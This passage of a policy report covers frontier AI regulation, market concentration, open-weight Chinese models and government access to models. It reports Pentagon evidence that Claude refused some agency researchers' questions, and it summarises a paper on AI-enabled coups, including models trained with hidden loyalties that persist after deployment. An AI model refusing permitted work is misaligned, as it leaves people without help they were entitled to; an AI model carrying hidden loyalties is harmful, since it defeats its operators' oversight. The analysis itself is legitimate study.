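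Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, Just Security reports, but download counts don't reliably show how much a model is used. One engineer may download a model many times and never use it in a product, while a company can download it once and serve millions of people.

The price gap also depends on how it is measured and which models are compared. According to the committees, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Models need different numbers of tokens to finish the same job, so the cost per task is a better guide. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about 2.5 times as much as GLM-5.2 at $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These figures don't include what it costs a company to run a model on its own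 servers.

The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in harmful ways that ordinary security tests miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system can have hidden faults. DoorDash already treats all output from its models as untrusted, whoever made the model. The committees make a stronger case about dependence. They describe Chinese developers taking heavy losses with state support while starting to tighten their commercial terms. A company that has built its product on a cheap model may find it expensive to switch.

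Their report makes 12 recommendations, including that the government keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. This would extend a Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, that excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. Cursor, Anysphere's coding platform, has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

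A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product without revealing where it came from. The disclosure proposals, under the heading "Know What Is Running", would require suppliers to name the models they build on. A bank or a power company could then decide for itself whether to use a product, and officials would have better figures than OpenRouter's on which models are in use. Disclosure would restrict users' access far less than a ban, but it would be hard to enforce for products built on models that have been modified several times.

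Rules like these can protect a federal agency from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the agency controls what it installs. They can't keep GLM-5.3 from criminals, in the US or abroad. A general ban on Chinese models would mostly burden people who obey it. Nearly half of the start-up founders surveyed by the investment firm Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, and their foreign competitors would still have access to all such models. Beijing's draft export controls could affect the supply of new Chinese weights more than any American ban.

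The committees' main remedy for dependence is a national initiative to build American open models, with public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training. That would widen access, but an American model has the same defect as a Chinese one once its weights are public. To limit the danger, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that laboratories that want antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security commit to publishing capable open models on a schedule, after independent risk evaluations. If each release roughly matched the best Chinese weights already available, it would add little risk and give American companies another supplier. A much more capable release would give its new abilities to attackers everywhere.

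## Effects of safety rules on competition and price

David Sacks and other critics argue that safety rules protect large AI companies from smaller rivals. Economists have long had similar concerns about regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes George Stigler, who wrote that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. The paper adds that AI is especially prone to this "capture" because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

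Safety rules could favour large companies in four ways. Compliance may cost a small company about as much as a large one. Rich companies can survive delays that would ruin poorer ones. Established companies may help write the rules, and officials may prefer to deal with firms they already trust.

### What compliance costs

If complying with safety rules cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 0.007% of revenue for a company earning $68 billion, 1% for one earning $500 million and 25% for one earning $20 million. The smallest company might have to close or sell itself.

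If the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the heavier ones in California and New York do, the company earning $20 million avoids the $5 million cost. Brookings counts about five to eight companies above California's threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report under New York's law.

The cut-off causes a smaller problem for companies just above it. A company with a 10% profit margin needs $50 million of extra revenue to earn back $5 million, so it would make less profit at $520 million in revenue than at $499 million. A fast-growing AI company would probably pass through that range within months.

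The $5 million figure is hypothetical, and the few published estimates are lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, it estimated about €644,000 for extra internal tests, €410,000 for outside tests, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. These add up to about €1.4 million per model, or 0.07% of the investment. That percentage understates the relative cost, because the investment includes the full price of chips that the developer could reuse.

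In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) criticizes the RAISE Act but gives a lower figure than The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules. He used several language models to estimate the work an early version of the act would require, and their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This method is weak. When the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), which published his article, tried it on a proposed federal reporting rule, the models' estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, against an official estimate of 333. AEI concluded that officials underestimate the hours such rules require, though one of the three models gave a lower estimate than the official one.

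| Annual cost | Revenue of $20 million | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $68 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: $5 million | 25% | 1% | 0.007% |
| The Future Society, one model: about $1.5 million | 7.5% | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| Rinehart's upper figure, at an assumed $200 an hour: $562,000 | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Neither estimate includes stronger security for model weights or the computing power needed to monitor users, so the cost could well be several times higher. But almost no frontier developer resembles the company in the left-hand column. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a 2026 frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up that had raised $500 million for such a programme would spend 1% of that money on a duty that cost $5 million to meet.

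Safety rules that cover smaller projects may burden them more than larger ones. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs.

### Delay and official preference

A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month can last a year without income. A three-month delay in releasing its only product uses up a quarter of that time. Much of the spending continues during the delay, since computing power accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to an Epoch AI study cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). A large company can sell its older models in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 was off the market.

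In 2026, however, the best-known American delays affected OpenAI and Anthropic. Such delays help competitors that the government doesn't review. The White House review covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so a start-up with a weaker model can launch while OpenAI waits. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could hand a victory to Chinese rivals.

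Favouritism by officials is harder to correct, because a revenue cut-off doesn't prevent it. The roughly 20 companies that the government approved for GPT-5.6 could start building on the model 13 days before their competitors. That head start probably matters little, but a permanent list of trusted partners could affect competition much more. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on economic research into switching costs, which shows that a supplier can profit from customers who would find it expensive to leave. If officials steer customers towards one developer's model early, that developer may be able to charge them more for years.

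### Industry influence on the rules

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying on all issues, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Anthropic's lobbying covered AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by April, AI companies and their backers had also put almost $200 million into super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

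AI companies don't all want the same rules. Fortune found Anthropic and OpenAI backing opposing bills. The Next Web (2026) reports that the industry's super PACs mostly support one national framework in place of state laws. The largest network, Leading the Future, has received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

Research suggests that companies use their influence more to weaken rules than to burden rivals. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts were mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen said companies influence policy by setting the agenda, an activity that would mostly not show up in lobbying figures. The 17 interviews can show how companies influence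 policy, but not how often the companies succeed.

California's legislation fits that pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to 30% of a model's computing cost for repeat violations. SB 53 has neither provision. Large developers gained from these changes, but start-ups do not seem to have lost.

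The EU's Code of Practice is a more ambiguous case. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to ASIS International, but the chairs of its safety chapter describe themselves as independent experts in a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the draft's most intensive duties mostly feasible for big companies. A newcomer might find them much harder to meet, although the safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

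Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI may threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies. They could press a central AI regulator to keep cheap competition out of their fields, which would hurt large and small AI companies alike.

### Evidence from European privacy law

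Frontier AI rules are too new to have a measurable effect on market shares. The best available comparison is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside companies each site contacted. One week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, the number of these connections had fallen by 15%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, chiefly Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

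The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. A market with four equal suppliers scores 0.25. A 17% rise would bring the score to about 0.29, the same as in a market where one supplier has 43% and the other three have 19% each.

Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group for the later months, and regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The recovery may therefore have happened more because websites stopped worrying about the law than because small suppliers learned to comply with it.

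*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect among the 4.1 million apps it tracked in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2%. The number of successful apps fell almost in proportion, so the lost apps included some that people would have wanted. The paper used an economic model to estimate the long-run loss to consumers at 32%.

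Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was deleting outdated and low-quality apps at the same time. The number of apps had begun to fall weeks before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. This is a serious objection to the figure for disappearances, and Google's stricter checks may also have reduced new launches. The law probably still had some effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs.

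Evidence on profits shows a milder effect. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, compared 276,638 companies outside the EU by how much their industries sold to European consumers. Profits fell by 2.1% at the most exposed technology companies, sales did not change, and the effect faded from 2019. An earlier version of the paper, summarised by Citi, had reported an 8% fall in profits for companies targeting EU markets. Small companies did worse than large ones when Frey and Presidente measured size by staff or assets, but not when they used sales. They do not claim to have proved that the EU's privacy law was the cause.

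*Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* (2020), a Finnish study, also found that small and medium-sized European companies that relied heavily on data fared worst. Surveys cited by MIT Sloan put compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for large ones, so costs rose with firm size, though probably more slowly than revenue. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the GDPR made data 20% more expensive for European firms but raised their total production costs by only 0.1–0.5%.

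Large companies also have an interest in this debate. Amazon sponsored a study that stresses the GDPR's burden on small firms, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025).

Much of this evidence does not apply to American frontier AI laws. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app, and it restricts a source of income. SB 53 covers only a few companies and does not restrict what they sell. The EU's AI Act is closer to the GDPR because it has no revenue test. Customers could behave similarly under both the American and EU AI laws. Websites may have kept using Google partly because a well-known supplier seemed legally safer, and a hospital might choose an AI model for the same reason.

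### Why a few companies lead without regulation

The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI estimates in *Sovereign by necessity?*. At that rate, a $500 million training cost rises in about three days by $5 million, which equals the entire illustrative compliance cost. Projections for late 2027 are $1 billion to $3 billion per model.

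Chips are a second barrier for newcomers, who have to compete with Google and Microsoft for scarce hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Skilled staff cost less than chips but are also hard to get. The Future Society estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost €41 million for a year of staff and €413 million for hardware. Large companies also have an advantage in data, because they can afford to license books and news archives and can learn from their many users which answers people prefer.

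Repealing safety rules would remove none of these barriers. A rule can still make them slightly worse, and it would do the most harm if it restricted the open-weight models that let small companies avoid the cost of training.

### Whether cheaper models catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage of rich developers will shrink by itself. They start from a formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

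L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the training computation in FLOP, and 1.7 is the lowest loss any model could reach. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each further tenfold increase in spending reduces the loss by a smaller amount.

They then compare a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make computation go 2.8 times as far. Their formula gives these results:

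| Years from the start | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 (the peak) |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

People who only want to use a model catch up faster, because the price of running a model of given quality has fallen at least ninefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models on a standard test. Their data on training supported the thesis less well, since the gap looked constant or growing when they compared models by size.

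The thesis assumes that small developers get every improvement in algorithms immediately, which is doubtful when leading companies keep their methods secret. It also assumes that everyone trains on the same kind of text. Gundlach and colleagues accept that training by trial and error, or on data that models generate themselves, could give leaders abilities that the formula doesn't cover.

A small gap in loss can also make a large practical difference, especially in a contest. Models released only months apart had opposite results on AISI's Zero Energy network. The cheap models that compete with American ones today come from Chinese companies whose training runs a developer with $1,000 could not afford. The argument seems right about a given ability soon becoming cheap to use, but it is much less convincing as a prediction that small companies will build the best models.

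### Price, choice and quality

At the prices of June 2026, a job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $20 on Fable 5 and $10 on Opus 4.8. On a model in the cheap range that Gundlach and colleagues studied, it would cost roughly $0.60 to $1.20. A buyer who can accept lower quality already has inexpensive options, many of them Chinese, and rules affect price, choice of supplier and quality in different ways:

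| Rule | Price | Choice of supplier | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety reports from large developers | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | Buyers can compare risks |
| Filters on every request | Higher, as each answer needs more computing | Favours companies with spare chips | Fewer dangerous answers, more wrongful refusals |
| Review before release | Cheaper new models arrive later | Rivals outside the review gain time | Users wait for improvements |
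| Limits on open weights | Higher if cheap competitors disappear | Fewer suppliers | Less freedom to adapt a model |

A fixed compliance cost gives a company no direct reason to raise its price, because serving one more customer costs the same as before. Such a cost raises prices only if it drives competitors out. A filter that runs on every request adds to the cost of every answer, so customers will probably pay for part of it even in a competitive market. Delay can also keep prices high. While officials tested GPT-5.6 Terra, most customers kept paying for GPT-5.5, which cost twice as much.

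### How common rules could help newcomers

Supporters of regulation reply that applying the same rules to every developer can make it easier for lesser-known companies to compete with famous ones. A bank may trust OpenAI because of its reputation, which a start-up lacks. If both companies had to pass the same tests, the bank would have a reason to consider the cheaper start-up. The Future Society reports a related concern that businesses may hesitate to build on general-purpose models if nobody guarantees how those models behave. A single standard would also spare small companies from answering a different safety questionnaire for every customer.

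The GDPR offers some evidence that new rules can create a market for specialists. Websites' use of suppliers that help with privacy compliance more than doubled in 2018, and Frey and Presidente found that companies affected by the law patented more privacy technology. But in the weeks when websites were least sure what the law required, they favoured the biggest suppliers, so a vague standard may do newcomers more harm than good.

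The benefit also depends on customers believing the results. SB 53 lets a company write its own report, which does little to convince customers if the company is a little-known start-up. An outside evaluation would be more persuasive. The Future Society estimates that one costs roughly €100,000 to €410,000 per model, which a company that can train a model can afford. A public body could pay that fee for small developers.

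Compliance may become cheaper as AI tools take on more of the work. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that legislators could delay some duties until AI tools can carry them out. Automation would help small companies most with documents and reports, and less with security, because a start-up has to protect its model weights from the same thieves as Google does.

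## Power held by governments and a few companies

A safety rule can shift power without changing market shares if it lets some people use a model that everyone else must wait for or can use only in a weaker form. Howard (2023) based his case against licensing on this danger in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was replying to the scheme that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had proposed the same month. "Dislightenment" is his word for a retreat from the Enlightenment belief that ordinary people can be trusted with education, the vote and technology.

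### Howard's argument

The essay's central argument has four premises:

1. Licensing leaves full use of the strongest models to a few approved institutions, because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe in everyone's hands.
2. If AI becomes extremely capable, those models give their holders great power over everyone else.
3. Nobody can reliably check the holders. They know more than the officials who supervise them, and people who want power will seek jobs in the companies and in the licensing body.
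4. Wide access would check them, because most people would use the models to create and to protect.

If all four are true, licensing may create a worse danger than the misuse it prevents. The argument depends on AI becoming extremely powerful. If progress stalls, Howard thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary and cause some regulatory capture, and that society could tolerate this.

He defines full use as having the weights, so that a person can study, retrain and run the model without restriction. He thinks a hosted chatbot gives only limited access to the model. He would regulate what people do with AI instead, through rules for risky uses such as medicine and a duty to disclose any connection between an AI system and sensitive infrastructure.

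Others have since made similar arguments. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which people can't inspect or adapt the services they depend on. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) compares AI to railways and electricity, which changed who could build wealth and power. That comparison doesn't clearly favour open weights, since governments often dealt with powerful railways by making them serve every customer on published terms.

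### Who has the strongest models

Howard's distinction between having the full model and having limited access to it fits 2026 well. The public can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but under stricter limits than government testers had, and only OpenAI decides who gets the weights. Licensing did not cause this. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, two months before the executive order on government review. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their weights private, so ending government review would not make OpenAI publish Astra's weights. Howard lists other causes of concentrated power, including Google's data and its control of its own chips.

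He also expected controls to fail because thieves would copy the weights and volunteers could train large models by linking their gaming computers over the internet. This seems to conflict with his fear of concentrated power, since the more easily models spread, the less exclusive they are. He answered that criminals, spies and large organisations would get copies while law-abiding people went without.

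So far the controls have held better than he expected. Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by the end of 2025, and Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) says AI is moving into ever larger data centres instead of becoming more distributed. Thefts may still happen, however. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, roughly the level needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff.

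It is less certain how much power the best models give their users. These models can break into a hardened test network, but developers who lost Fable 5 in June merged about as much code without it. RUSI cautions that good results before release don't show how useful a model will be in a real operation, where tools and human skill also matter. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets without privileged access, using a model that was already on sale.

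### Whether wide access would check them

The attack on Hugging Face is the best example in support of Howard's argument. Hosted models refused to help the company investigate, so it used a Chinese model whose weights it had downloaded and could run without anyone's permission.

But attackers gain from wide access too. In an open letter in August 2026, technology companies predicted that AI would carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They also wrote that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them, though, and in Project Glasswing repairs fell far behind discoveries.

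Howard is surely right that most people would use the models well, but for some dangers the majority matters less than the number of people who would not. If n people each have an independent chance q of carrying out a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 10 attackers each have a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. With 1,000 attackers, it is about 63%, and defenders would have to cut each attacker's chance a hundredfold to return it to 1%. Howard's partial answer is to secure the equipment an attacker needs. If benchtop DNA printers could be used to make a dangerous virus, he would harden the printers, a much smaller job than controlling all the world's computers. That would lower each attacker's chance without restricting any model, but it has to happen before the model is widely available.

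Releasing a model's weights also doesn't give people the computing power needed to run it. Someone with eight Nvidia H100 chips can run one copy of Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision. A company with 100,000 of those chips could run 12,500 copies at once, all working on the same problem. How much power a model gives its user depends heavily on how many chips the user can afford. This makes access to AI less equal than the vote, which Howard compares it to, because each voter has only one vote.

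Open weights limit a provider's power over the people who use its model. The provider can't withdraw a downloaded copy, read what people ask it, or quietly change its answers on a political subject. But open weights do little to limit the power of a government or company that has the same model and thousands of times as much computing power as other users.

### Use inside companies and the state

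Howard's concern applies most directly to the time before a model is released, when the developer's staff can already use it. Suppose a company finishes a better model every four months and normally releases it two months later. Its staff then have a better model than the public half the time. If a government review adds a month, the share rises to three quarters of the time. If a stage for trusted partners adds another month, the public is always at least one model behind. The effect is smaller if the review overlaps with the company's own testing, as some of Astra's may have done.

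A company can also use its best model to build the next one. In June 2026, in a post quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. He does not want to slow AI down, but he argued that a company that says it wants to should restrict itself first, whereas Anthropic used its model for such research and limited outsiders' use. Howard claimed his rule would freeze the frontier, but it wouldn't, because a close rival could use the top model to build a better one.

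Companies have a strong reason to release their models because they need customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors of their growth while assuring governments that their models are safe. A company that earned enough from using its best model itself would have less reason to sell it.

Outsiders know little about unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December that such models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but did not name the models or say what else they are used for. Some other information has come out through accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI later said it could have reacted to sooner. The executive order's review begins with a planned release to trusted partners, so a model that a company keeps for itself may never be reviewed.

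*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide which staff and AI systems may use a model and for what, and share some of this information with governments. These measures would not delay public access, but outsiders would still rely heavily on each company's account of its own conduct.

The government is also trying to get the strongest models to its own staff quickly. On 5 June 2026, three days after the order on pre-release review, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also requires the systems to operate lawfully and be "reliable, robust, steerable,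 and controllable". A week later, the Commerce Department issued the order that ended public access to Fable 5.

A military has good reason to want tools that do what they are told. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that coups have usually needed many people's cooperation, and that soldiers and officials can refuse. They describe three ways AI could weaken that protection:

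- A head of state or company could replace people who might refuse with AI systems that obey.
- Someone involved in training a model could give it a hidden loyalty, which would stay in place after a government or army adopted it.
- A small group could have sole use of exceptional abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

They want models to refuse to help anyone seize power, outside testers to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to share access to the strongest abilities. The last proposal partly addresses Howard's concern without requiring the weights to be published. They are warning about what could happen, and nobody has documented an attempt to seize power this way.

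### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department is the best test so far of whether anyone can restrain those who control powerful AI models. The military was already using Claude, Anthropic's model, on classified systems, and reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in February Anthropic refused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's request to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

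On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let his department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has confirmed.

The Pentagon argues that a model that refuses to cooperate during an operation could cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence for this: Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters can remove a president and Congress can limit the military, but neither chose Anthropic's terms.

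Anthropic argues that the ruling against it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). It also says the government retaliated against the company for its public statements on AI safety, and that Congress wrote the law for hostile suppliers.

The courts have split:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
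|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No, though the dissenting judge disagreed |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed failed contract talks |
| Result | Designation invalid, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, so both courts could be right about the risk, but they can't easily both be right about the motive. The appeals court also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but treated this as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

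Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises the appeals court's reasoning. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the official version of Claude after delivery, but the court ruled that the designation was justified because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm asks whether a transport company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply chain risk.

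Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News reports up to 5 December mention no decision.

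The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying a product whose terms it disliked. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, so the Pentagon also had an alternative. Barring contractors from using Claude is harder to justify as a response to a disagreement over terms.

In February, one department wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude, and in June another cut off everyone else's use of two newer models. The two decisions are consistent if the state can be trusted with abilities that it denies to others, as most people accept for some weapons. Howard doubts that the state can be trusted in this way. The litigation supports him only in part. A company refused the military and a judge ruled against the government, but the ruling took almost six months and left the other designation in force.

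### The cryptography findings

Companies and the state can also share an advantage. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

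Withholding the method makes sense while people still depend on the affected systems, because anyone who has it might be able to attack them. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

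Anthropic had published its findings when doing so was safer. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither finding affected systems in use, so other researchers could examine the work without putting anyone at risk.

People outside the arrangement have had to rely on vague and partly conflicting statements. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the weaknesses mainly endanger secrets that must stay safe for years, but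 a hospital that can't replace all its systems at once still doesn't know which to replace first.

The NSA protects American secrets and intercepts foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries have not yet fixed. There is no public evidence that it has used this weakness. Switching to new cryptography won't protect encrypted messages that somebody has already recorded.

The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. The joint statement announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries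 will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would leave the weaknesses in place for someone else to find.

Her argument is about research and doesn't require immediate publication. Temporary secrecy seems justified here because a repair is known and both companies have given dates for their own repairs. Secrecy would be harder to defend if it continued after most people had switched, or if only officials and the two companies ever learned what was wrong.

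### Favouritism in choosing who gets access

When officials help choose who gets a model first, they can reward allies and punish critics. The risk is greater because the rules for the strongest American models are secret. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, where the AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under a published law. RUSI also reports that Trump and other officials favour the government buying stakes in AI companies, after it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned part of one developer would profit from delaying that developer's rivals.

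Documented events and fears about what might happen are easy to confuse:

| Concern | What is on record | What nobody has documented |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing a critic | One court found that the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic; another found no link to its speech | That the June export order had the same motive |
| Rewarding political allies | Officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers without publishing criteria | Access given or refused because of party loyalty |
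| Financial self-interest | Officials favour government stakes in AI companies | A release decision made to benefit an investment |
| Control of what models tell people | Trump signed an order against "woke AI" | A secret demand about content as a condition of release |

The Center for American Progress finds it easy to imagine such a secret demand, given how the administration has treated other critics. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

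The record contains one disputed case of retaliation, and the system would make favouritism easy to hide. The blank entries in the right-hand column are not evidence of abuse, but they are only weak evidence that officials have behaved well, because a company that lost early access for political reasons might never learn why.

### Merging frontier development into one project

Some people would accept the concentration of power and try to control it better. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with companies. They would start with a pilot, raise investment gradually, bring in the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Access to scarce chips would give companies and countries a reason to join.

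He wrote in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Only a few companies or states could afford that, so he thinks the realistic alternatives to a joint project are giant projects run by big technology companies or single countries. He expects a joint project to be more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than either. He admits that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made frontier models cheaper.

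A joint project could reduce the pressure to release a model before a rival does, and allied governments could watch one another. Under the June order, by contrast, Britain had no say in whether its officials could use Fable 5. How much the allies could restrain Washington would depend on whether they had votes, model weights or data centres of their own.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) concludes that merging Western AGI projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. It finds the effects on security and on racing with China harder to predict. A single project would attract more protection but would also be a more valuable target.

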